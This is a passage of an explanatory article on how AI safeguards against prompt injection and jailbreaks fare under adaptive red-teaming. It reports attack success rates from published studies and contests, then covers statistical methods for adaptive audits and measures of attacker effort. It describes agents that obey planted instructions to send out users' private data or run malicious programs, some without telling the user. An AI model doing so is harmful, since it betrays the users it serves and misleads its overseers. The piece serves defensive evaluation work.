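But they also found that all the failures came from malfunctions or quality problems, because the testers had designed each test to succeed if everything worked. Leaving out such failures would give a success rate of 100%, whatever the interceptor's real reliability. New faults also kept appearing. The ground-based system had twelve intercept tests after Kadish's testimony, from October 2002 to May 2017. Six failed because of problems with the interceptor or its kill vehicle, not counting the disputed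 glancing blow of 2006.

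## How far results fall when AI safeguards meet adaptive attackers

Researchers can measure the effect of adaptation on an AI safeguard by attacking it twice, once with a fixed set of attacks and once with attacks developed against that safeguard. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this for twelve published safeguards. They reached attack success rates above 90% for most of them, although the developers of the majority had reported rates near zero. Before 2021, researchers had similarly broken published protections against images altered to fool a classifier, repeatedly and often with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, for example, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such images.

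### Twelve published safeguards

Three of the twelve safeguards add instructions to the model's prompt, three train the model on earlier attacks, four filter what the model reads or writes, and two rely on a check that is supposed to be secret from attackers. For each safeguard, Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attacker they expected to work best from four options: a program that uses the model's gradients, a language model trained to write attacks, an automated search that keeps revising its best attempts, and human contestants. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power.

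Eight of the safeguards were tested on AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and calendars. Each trial used one of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public test environment. In these scenarios, the agent works on an ordinary task and comes across planted instructions to do something harmful. The fixed attack used one ready-made template. The automated search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and succeeded if any of them worked. For the other four safeguards, the trained attacker made 32 runs at each request or text, with five attempts per run.

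The table's figures for agent scenarios are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a specially trained model. A dash means the paper's text gives no separate rate for fixed attacks.

| Safeguard | Type | One trial | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Instructions | Agent scenario | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Instructions | Agent scenario | 21% | 95% |
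| RPO | Instructions | Harmful request | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Harmful request | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Task with planted text | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Agent scenario | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Agent scenario | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Agent scenario | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Agent scenario | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Agent scenario | 28% | 90% |
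| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Text to classify | near zero | over 80% |
| MELON | Hidden check | Agent scenario | 0% | 89% |

The two Data Sentinel figures measure different things. Its developers reported the share of attacks the check missed, while the 80% figure measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's.

Some fixed attacks also succeed often. The fixed attack worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 30% of scenarios with no safeguard and in 28% with Spotlighting or Model Armor, so these safeguards hardly helped. If a developer had reported a rate near zero for a similar safeguard, part of the drop in performance under adaptive attack would come from the change of model or benchmark rather than from adaptation.

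The ready-made attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with or without a safeguard, but the automated search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without one. A developer who tested a filter on this model with only the ready-made attack would therefore have recorded a perfect result, even though the attack would have failed without the filter too.

Some safeguards did help GPT-5 Mini against the search, which succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues conclude that instruction-based safeguards make a model no more robust. Their result with Spotlighting is evidence against this, but only weak evidence, because they ran the search once per scenario and its results vary widely from run to run.

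PIGuard resisted attacks best among the agent safeguards on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep what little robustness they have if developers tuned them to block fewer harmless inputs.

The human contest had more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, and the contestants together beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

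The contest results look very different when counted by submission instead of by scenario. With MELON in place, 0.4% of submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. With PromptGuard, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, because contestants chose how much effort to put into each challenge and could carry over what they had learned, so the two groups of submissions were not alike.

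Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent plans all its actions before it reads any outside material, because the attack is then guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. Such designs suit fewer tasks, but because they were left out, the fact that all twelve tested safeguards broke is not evidence that every design breaks. The rates also can't be used to rank the twelve, since the benchmarks and attackers differ. The stated aim was to find out whether each safeguard works at all against a strong attacker, not how hard it is to break.

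### Better attacks and more attempts

An attacker with 800 queries has an advantage over a single ready-made attack even if the attacker learns nothing from them, so the gap in the table reflects both better attacks and more attempts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports the two effects separately.

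CAISI tested agents running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the user tasks in one AgentDojo environment. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back while designing the attacks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments.

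Allowing more attempts made a smaller difference. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed. The average reached only 80% because the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, and repeating an attack helps little on a task where it almost never works.

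CAISI adds that an average over tasks can hide results on the tasks that matter most. The 57% average gives sending a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as running a malicious program, which was one of the tasks with a high success rate.

The experiment covers one model, now old, and the two comparisons use different sets of tasks, so the increases of 70 and 23 percentage points are not exact shares of a total effect. The results still show that new attacks alone can turn a low success rate into a high one.

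### Gemini before and after training on attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which Google DeepMind set its automated attackers a harder task. A single planted text had to work across many conversations that the attacker had not seen. The attack success rate is the share of test conversations in which the best text made the model send the user's private data to the attacker.

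The researchers used three automated methods to develop texts against Gemini 2.0 without a safeguard, then tried those texts on the model with each of eight safeguards. For the adaptive test, they developed new texts against the protected model. The table gives the highest rate any of the three methods reached.

| Safeguard on Gemini 2.0 | Texts developed without it | Texts developed against it |
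|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 68% | 98% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 82% |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 77% | 95% |
| Warning placed after the retrieved text | 6% | 11% |
| Filter for statistically unusual text | 99.8% | 75% |
| Model checks for an attack itself | 44% | 66% |
| Classifier that reads the retrieved text | 68% | 15% |
| Classifier that reads only the user's request and the model's response | 0.4% | 3% |

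Adaptation raised the highest rate for six of the eight safeguards and lowered it for two. An attacker who can reuse old texts cannot do worse by adapting, so the two lower figures reflect a weakness in the attack programs. Shi and colleagues suspect that these two safeguards gave the programs poor feedback without making the model safer. A tester should therefore try both old and adapted texts and report the higher rate. For the classifier that reads the retrieved text, that rate is 68% rather than 15%.

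Two safeguards kept the attack success rate at 11% or below even in the adaptive test, much better than any safeguard in the study of twelve. One likely reason is that Nasr and colleagues' search could write a separate text for each scenario. Spotlighting appears in both studies, with adaptive attack success rates of 82% on Gemini 2.0 and 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. A set of 1,799 prompts containing attack texts developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues then developed new texts against Gemini 2.5, and the best of these succeeded in 94.6% of conversations in a scenario involving a shared calendar. They say that without the new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

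Adaptation does not account for the whole difference between 18% and 94.6%, because the first figure is an average over many prompts and the second is the result of the best text in one scenario. It is fairer to compare the models using adaptive attacks on both. Over six combinations of scenario and attack method, the attacks' success rate averaged 47 percentage points lower for Gemini 2.5 than for Gemini 2.0, but the improvement was very uneven. In the calendar scenario, one method's success rate fell from 98.6% to zero, while the most successful method's fell only from 100% to 94.6%. Training had blocked some kinds of attack but had little effect on another, and an attacker would choose the one that still worked.

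Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 brought that 94.6% down to 6.2%. Shi and colleagues tested the model without the other protections Google puts around its products, so these rates don't describe the Gemini that customers use.

### Public contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in which many people with different ideas attacked the same models. The security company Gray Swan ran it in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and about 62,000 of those attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The average success rate by session was 12.7%, with 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside material and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Contestants got every model to commit every kind of violation in the contest, so the success rate by target was 100%.

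The organisers then made a fixed test set from 4,700 of the successful attacks. With one query per kind of violation, the attacks succeeded for 20% to 60% of the kinds, depending on the model. With ten queries per kind, they succeeded for nearly all kinds on most models, including models that had not been in the contest. A fixed set can therefore be a severe test while its attacks are still new, if skilled people wrote them.

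Gray Swan's next large contest on agents dealt only with hidden instructions. An attack succeeded only if the agent followed the instructions and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Contestants broke every model, with success rates per attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest, with no sign that contestants were running out of working attacks.

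Averages per attempt are a poor measure of what the most skilled attackers can do. A few people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One contestant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that had worked on one model also worked on the others. The 44 attacks in their test set that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tested Opus 4.5 only with attacks found on Qwen3 VL would have measured a success rate of zero, even though contestants broke Opus 4.5 in a third of the scenarios. Fixed test sets mislead in this way whenever their attacks come from older or weaker models, as the attacks in public test sets usually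 do.

### Success by number of attempts

Some developers' system cards for new models now show how attackers' success rate grows with the number of attempts. The table gives results for four versions of Anthropic's Claude, taken from accounts of the system cards in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

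| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Opus 4.6, coding, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's hidden-instruction benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's hidden-instruction benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |

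A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeds only 4.7% of the time (first column), but an attacker with a hundred attempts usually gets through. The success rate still rises more slowly than it would if attempts were independent, in which case it would reach 99% by the hundredth. As in CAISI's test, some targets resist repeated attempts much better than others.

The same model's attack success rate can also vary widely between tests. Opus 4.5's rate was 4.7% on the benchmark but 0.5% in the contest, partly because the benchmark uses strong attacks while the contest figure includes all of the beginners' failed attempts. Attackers never broke Opus 4.6 in the coding test but broke it most of the time when it operated a graphical interface, a difference that a single figure for "prompt injection" would hide.

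Models seem to be improving. On Gray Swan's hidden-instruction benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. Schneier quotes Anthropic's figures for rival models as 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons come from Anthropic, whose own model did best, though an outside firm built the benchmark.

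The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a still better result for Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.3%. This result is strong evidence if red-teamers developed new attacks against Opus 5, but much weaker evidence if they reused attacks that had worked on earlier models. Google DeepMind ran into this problem when its old attacks made Gemini 2.5 look safe.

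### Test rates and real attacks

None of these studies measured how often real attackers succeed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests give a better idea of how safeguards will hold up against real adversaries than fixed tests do, because human contestants adapt. But the contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' study could read the whole conversation before planting their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker would often have to guess both.

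For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That claim is too strong, because the rates average over all contestants, and a skilled attacker could do better than the average contestant even with less information.

None of these studies counted how many malicious texts agents encounter in ordinary use, so their per-attempt rates cannot be converted into a number of incidents.

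Companies also combine several safeguards, whereas most of these experiments tested one safeguard or an unprotected model. Extra layers often help, but a layer that stops many attacks can still fail to stop a persistent attacker. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's added safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's added safeguards lowered an adaptive automated attacker's success rate on a single attempt from 7.03% to 2.09%. Nasr and colleagues could still get past several filters used together.

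Results from deployed systems are harder to interpret when no attack succeeds. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts failed. By the rule of three, 6,000 independent failures would put the success rate below 0.05%, but the participants could revise their attempts and may not have included a real expert. Willison thinks the way developers train their models has made such attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

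Gray Swan has since made its contest on hidden instructions a recurring event, partly because fixed benchmarks go out of date quickly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between the end of 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a separate three-week contest with large prizes, in which participants attack agents in software that companies deploy.

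## Statistical tests that stay valid when the tester adapts

An adaptive tester finds weaknesses that a fixed set of attacks misses, but reliability is hard to infer from the results. Standard calculations assume a plan made in advance, whereas an adaptive tester chooses each case, and when to stop, after seeing earlier results. Statisticians have developed tests whose error rates hold however the tester makes those choices. These tests can quickly show that a system falls short of a standard, but showing that it meets the standard takes longer and requires stronger assumptions.

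### How peeking raises the error rate

Suppose a developer correctly claims that a filter stops exactly 90% of attacks. An engineer rejects the claim if the binomial probability of seeing at least as many failures as she did is 5% or less. If she runs 20 trials and tests once at the end, she needs five failures to reject, which happens 4% of the time. If she tests after every trial and stops at the first significant result, two failures in the first three trials are enough, and so are three in the first eight. She then has a 9% chance of wrongly rejecting the claim by the twentieth trial.

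The error rate keeps growing as the tester checks the results more times. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that it can reach 100% if the tester may keep checking indefinitely. In 10,000 simulations for *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), repeated looks at an ordinary 95% interval produced a false positive 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single planned look.

The statistician Anscombe called this practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, and it is still common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

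Choosing cases by their results causes a similar problem, as when the tester mistook the worst chance result among twenty equally well-blocked strategies for a weakness. In that example, testing each strategy's five trials separately at the 5% level would give a 16% chance of rejecting a correct 90% claim at least once.

Bayesian analysts can avoid the stopping problem if their prior expresses what they believed before seeing any data. Ramdas and colleagues acknowledge that planned peeking does not affect such an analysis. Analysts who use a default prior for convenience still face the problem.

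### Testing by betting

The engineer can keep a running score, as if betting against the developer's claim of a 90% success rate, instead of repeating an ordinary test. The score starts at 1. Before each trial, she names a rival success rate, say 70%. After the trial, she multiplies the score by the probability of the outcome at 70% divided by its probability at 90%. A failure multiplies the score by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and a success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

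If the filter stops 90% of attacks, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1, so the bet is fair. If the filter is better than claimed, she can expect to lose.

She rejects the claim when the score reaches 20. Three failures in a row bring it to 27, and four failures with five successes bring it to 23. This threshold limits the chance of rejecting a true claim to at most 5%, a result called Ville's inequality. Because the bet is fair, her expected score under a true claim is at most 1 no matter when she stops. If the score had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, she could stop whenever it did. Since the score is never negative, her expected score would then be more than 0.05 × 20, or 1, which contradicts that limit.

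Statisticians call such a score an e-process. It is never negative, and if the hypothesis being tested is true, the score's expected value is at most 1 under any stopping rule. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) traces the spread of e-processes and related methods since 2016, including their use in companies' online experiments.

The argument still holds when the trials differ. The engineer may switch to another kind of attack because the last one failed, as long as she sets each bet before she sees the outcome. The hypothesis is now that the filter stops every kind of attack she tries at least 90% of the time. If that is true, she cannot expect to gain from any bet. A score of 20 is therefore evidence that at least one kind gets through more than 10% of the time, but it does not estimate the filter's average reliability.

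Suppose an analyst had started this bet before the Ground-Based Interceptor's first intercept test in 1999. The interceptor failed nine of 20 tests, which would have brought the score to about 1,240. The Missile Defense Agency counts eight failures, which would have brought it to about 320. Either score would reject the claim that the interceptor had at least a 90% chance of success in every test, even if the agency planned each test based on the result of the last one. Neither score shows that the current version falls below 90%, because the four most recent attempts all succeeded.

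This flexibility has a price. The table compares three ways of testing the 90% claim with at most 20 trials.

| Method | Wrongly rejects a filter that stops 90% | Correctly rejects a filter that stops 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test once, after trial 20 | 4% | 76% |
| Exact test after every trial | 9% | 81% |
| Betting score after every trial | 2% | 62% |

The betting score detects fewer bad filters than the single planned test, partly because some of the permitted 5% error has to be left for trials after the twentieth. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) describes a comparison in which an e-process detected a real effect 44% of the time and a fixed test 90% of the time. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) gives rates of 79% and 91%, respectively, for another problem. Both papers propose tests that avoid most of this loss, but they start from a classical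 test with a planned number of observations, which an open-ended red-teaming exercise may not have.

Flexible stopping can also save trials. In simulations for *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), a sequential test stopped after 1,806 observations on average, while the fixed test always took 2,676. The saving depends on how large the true effect is. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a saving of more than 20% of the planned sample when the effect is 25% larger than the researchers planned for.

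### The model's null and the auditor's null

Developers often probe an AI system with 10 to 50 cases that they choose as they go. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use e-processes to work out what such a small audit can establish. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of a given input distribution and on which the system's success rate is below a threshold q.

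The auditor tests two hypotheses. One, the "model's null", is that there is no failure mode, meaning that every group with a share of at least ε meets the threshold. The auditor bets against this by choosing a group, drawing a case from it at random and scoring the system's answer. If the score reaches 20, the auditor concludes that a failure mode exists.

The "auditor's null" is the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within m cases and then keep choosing groups below the threshold. The auditor tests this hypothesis with another score, which rises with each success. The system passes the audit when that score reaches 20.

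Zhou and colleagues prove that a valid test has little chance of passing a system before the budget runs out. With a budget of 40 cases, an auditor who has found no failure mode after 30 may still find one in the last 10, and the first 30 results don't show whether that will happen. A rule that passed sound systems early would therefore pass flawed ones early just as often, so holding the error rate to 5% also limits the chance of an early pass for sound systems to at most 5%.

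A system can have a failure mode that the auditor never finds, in which case both hypotheses are false. The paper's central theorem rules this out, as the budget grows without limit, for any strategy that eventually settles on groups below the threshold whenever a failure mode exists. Exactly one of the two hypotheses is then true, and passing the audit means that the system has no failure mode. Random sampling combined with a model that learns where the system fails can meet this condition in theory, but the theorem does not give a finite budget that would be enough in practice.

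At most one of the two hypotheses can be true, so the auditor can run both scores at the 5% level without correcting for testing twice.

### Audits of three systems

The main experiment used 448 science questions from a public test set. Zhou and colleagues simulated which questions a system got right, so they knew where its weaknesses were. They set the threshold at 85% and the minimum share at 5%, then gave the system a weakness in chemistry, with accuracy there of 25% to 40% in the severe version and 60% to 77% in the mild one. They ran 100 audits per setting, each with up to 250 questions. The adaptive auditor was a group of small neural networks. After every answer, it re-estimated which questions the system was likely to get wrong. It had the question text but no subject labels.

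They compared four ways of betting. The simplest uses a fixed rival rate, like the 70% in the earlier example. But if the true rate is 85%, a score based on 70% tends to shrink even though the 90% claim is false. Another version estimates the rival rate from earlier answers.

The remaining two versions, one with a fixed rate and one with an estimated rate, divide the opening stake among many possible starting points, because an auditor who has to search for a weakness loses most of the score before finding one. With the bet of 70% against 90%, 60 successes in a row leave the score so low that it takes 17 straight failures to reach 20. If the engineer had divided her stake equally among 100 starting points, six straight failures would be enough. In the experiment, the version that combined a divided stake with estimated rates detected weaknesses most often.

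An auditor who knew exactly where the weakness was could reject the system's claim after 15 to 25 questions. The abstract reports rigorous conclusions "sometimes with as few as 20 observations", which can refer only to finding a failure, because a pass took more questions. At a threshold of 85%, the auditor needs at least 19 clean answers once the budget is spent, since 0.85^19 is just under 5%. The main experiment had a budget of 40 questions, so a pass took at least 58. With the smallest budget tested, ten questions, a pass took at least 28.

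Auditors that followed a fixed plan often missed the weakness and passed the flawed system. One of these auditors sampled evenly across known groups of questions, and another learned from 30 extra questions beforehand but did not update during the audit. These passes were correct under the auditor's null, because the system had passed those particular audits, but Zhou and colleagues warn that readers may take such a pass as proof of robustness. When the system had no failure mode, the adaptive auditors needed more questions to pass it because they were better at finding its weaker areas.

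They also audited a real AI pipeline that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories. The pipeline agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category and fell below the 83% threshold in 11 categories. In 40 repeated audits, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The combined betting method again found failures most often and with the fewest cases, apart from an auditor who knew the weak categories in advance. A test on a bird-photo classifier gave similar results.

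These experiments support using the method to find ordinary weaknesses, but none involved a safeguard under attack. All the auditors were automated, and the failures in the science and bird tests were simulated.

An audit may also end without a decision. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a betting test to detect whether a provider has secretly replaced an AI model. When the replacement was a model of another size from the same family, the test stopped after about 28 queries on average. When the provider had changed only a setting that controls how random the answers are, the test reached a decision within 200 queries less than 1% of the time. Reporting an undecided result as a pass would be a mistake, because the test has not shown that the system is safe.

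### What a pass leaves open

The minimum share matters a great deal when someone is attacking. Suppose a filter stops no attacks in a region that makes up 0.5% of the input distribution, but stops every attack elsewhere. The worst group with a 5% share contains that whole region plus inputs the filter handles perfectly, so the filter's success rate in that group is 90%. The filter therefore meets a 90% standard in every group with at least a 5% share, but an attacker who finds the region succeeds every time. In general, a region of complete failure can have a share of up to ε × (1 − q) without violating the model's null hypothesis.

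Lowering ε shrinks the region that can escape the standard but makes the search harder. With ε at 0.1%, the region can make up at most 0.01% of inputs, but an auditor who samples at random needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of drawing at least one from a failure mode of the minimum size.

The shares also depend on the distribution the auditor starts from. A hospital can start from the clinical notes it normally receives, but nobody has a comparable distribution for future attacks on a filter.

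Strictly, a pass rejects only the claim that every group the auditor chooses after the budget runs out is below the threshold. An auditor who found a failure mode and then moved on to reliable groups could therefore still pass the system. The score against the model's null would often reveal the failure first, but only if the auditor kept testing that failure mode for long enough.

The auditor also has to draw cases at random from the chosen group, whereas red-teamers write their own prompts. For audits that generate their own cases, Zhou and colleagues recommend limiting the conclusion to the distribution the generator produced. A failure found this way is real, but it may belong to a group smaller than ε. A pass shows only that the auditor did not settle on a failure mode among the cases the generator could produce.

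Readers therefore need to know the auditor's strategy and budget as well as the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the budgets of two jailbreaking methods reversed their ranking, and recommends reporting response limits and stopping rules.

The system or its attackers may also change after the audit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a 40-trial test of an AI agent doing banking tasks. The assessor issued a certificate at the ninth trial, and the agent violated security rules in 11 of the 31 trials that followed. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue for monitoring systems throughout their use, because users and inputs change after release. An e-process suits such monitoring, since its error rate holds however long the monitoring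 lasts.

### When the developer adapts to the test set

Developers learn from test results too. If a company repeatedly adjusts a filter using results from the same test set, the filter gradually fits that set, and its score can rise without any improvement on new attacks.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed that reusing a test set can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They then selected attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which was right on more than 63% of the test records.

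Their remedy is a "reusable holdout", a test set that the developer can consult only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The developer submits a quantity, such as the share of attacks that a new version blocks, and the algorithm calculates it on both the training set and the holdout. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, which the algorithm varies slightly at random, it returns the training figure, so the developer learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. The algorithm stops returning results when the budget runs out.

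The noise limits how much any single test record can affect the answers, a property called differential privacy. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false improvement, and the accuracy it reported was within about four percentage points of the true value.

In theory, the number of questions a developer can ask of a holdout with n test cases grows exponentially with n, provided that the number of answers revealing a large gap grows no faster than about n². A limit like this is hard to avoid. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can correctly answer about n³ questions when each may depend on earlier answers. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) lowered that number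 to roughly n². Few developers will ask that many questions, since n² is a million for a set of 1,000 cases.

The size of the test set is a more serious obstacle. Suppose a developer wants to ask 100 questions, with a budget of one large gap, and be 95% sure that every answer is within ten percentage points of the truth. The theorem behind Thresholdout requires about 1.4 million test cases. Using a fresh test set for each question would require about 415 cases per question, or 41,500 in all. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with less strict ones. But the proof doesn't cover those settings, so a developer who uses them has to rely on the experiment.

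Giving the developer only yes-or-no answers can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose she asks ten times whether the current version has met a target, then runs the final test on the same set. Ten such answers can lead her to at most 2^10, or 1,024, different final versions. To demonstrate 95% reliability on the reused set, the final version has to pass 194 trials in a row, compared with 59 on a fresh set. If it passes only ten trials, all without failure, the lower bound on its reliability is 37%, compared with 74% on a fresh set.

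Dwork and colleagues prove a general form of this result. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes another method that returns only yes or no, and *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions a related one for competition leaderboards. None of these methods works if the developer can see which attacks got through, because she can then block exactly those inputs.

Thresholdout's guarantees also assume that the test cases are independent draws from the distribution the system will face, so they do not cover attackers who change their methods after studying the new filter.

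## Measuring the effort a break takes

Red-teamers who adapt eventually get past most AI safeguards, so developers also need to know how much work a break takes. An expert might defeat one filter in ten minutes but need months of full-time work to defeat another. The second filter keeps out everyone who lacks the time, skill or money for that work.

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues proposed measuring a computer system's security by the number of breaches per unit of the attacker's effort. Engineers measure a machine's reliability by its failures per hour of operation, but a computer system may run for a year without anyone attacking it, so hours of operation are a poor guide to its security. Littlewood and colleagues called their idea tentative and listed questions that researchers would have to answer before anyone could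 use it.

In experiments described in their 1997 paper, *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson tried the idea on a real university computer network. Students with ordinary accounts attacked the network and logged the time they spent. Jonsson and Olovsson proposed that attackers go through three phases. In the learning phase, attackers know too little to achieve much. In the standard phase, they work through known methods and succeed more often. In the innovative phase, they have run out of known methods and must invent new ones, so breaches become rare again. The times between breaches in the standard phase fitted an exponential distribution, as they would if the rate of breaches per hour were constant.

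AI developers usually block the best-known jailbreaks before a red-teaming exercise starts. Red-teamers may therefore spend most of their hours learning or inventing, and the experiments do not show that the rate is constant in those phases.

### What clean hours rule out

If breaks occur at a constant rate of λ per hour of effort, the probability of no break in T hours is e^(−λT). When no break is seen in T hours, the 95% upper bound on λ is about 3/T, which is the rule of three with hours in place of trials. After 3,000 hours without a break, the rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 hours of public attack would produce ten breaks on average.

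A popular service can face 10,000 hours of attack in an afternoon if 10,000 people each try for an hour. An expert who needs 1,000 hours on average to find a break would take about six months of full-time work, but a hundred equally good experts searching independently could expect the first break after ten hours.

### Three tests of Anthropic's classifiers

The longest published records of this kind come from Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Sharma and colleagues described. According to Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months testing the prototype. None of them found a universal jailbreak. The 3,000-hour figure is cautious, since Sharma and colleagues' central estimate was 4,720 hours.

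The prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, so Anthropic revised it. For a week in February 2025, the company invited the public to try to make the new version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. A second person's jailbreak was borderline because he had to supply parts of the last answer himself, and the other two did not meet the contest's definition.

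Anthropic reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts on the next generation, Constitutional Classifiers++. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

The table gives the 95% lower bound on the average number of hours per break, assuming breaks occur at a constant rate. The bound is T/3 if there are no breaks in T hours, T/4.74 if there is one, and T/9.15 if there are four.

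| Test | Hours | What counts as a break | Breaks | At least this many hours per break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 3,000 | Universal jailbreak | 0 | 1,000 |
| Public demonstration | 3,700 | Universal jailbreak | 1 | 780 |
| Public demonstration | 3,700 | All eight questions answered | 4 | 400 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 1,700 | Universal jailbreak | 0 | 570 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 1,700 | High-risk vulnerability | 1 | 360 |

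The break in the public demonstration should not have surprised anyone who had done this calculation. Even if the system had been the same as the prototype, 3,000 hours without a successful attack would have been consistent with an average of up to 3.7 breaks in the next 3,700 hours.

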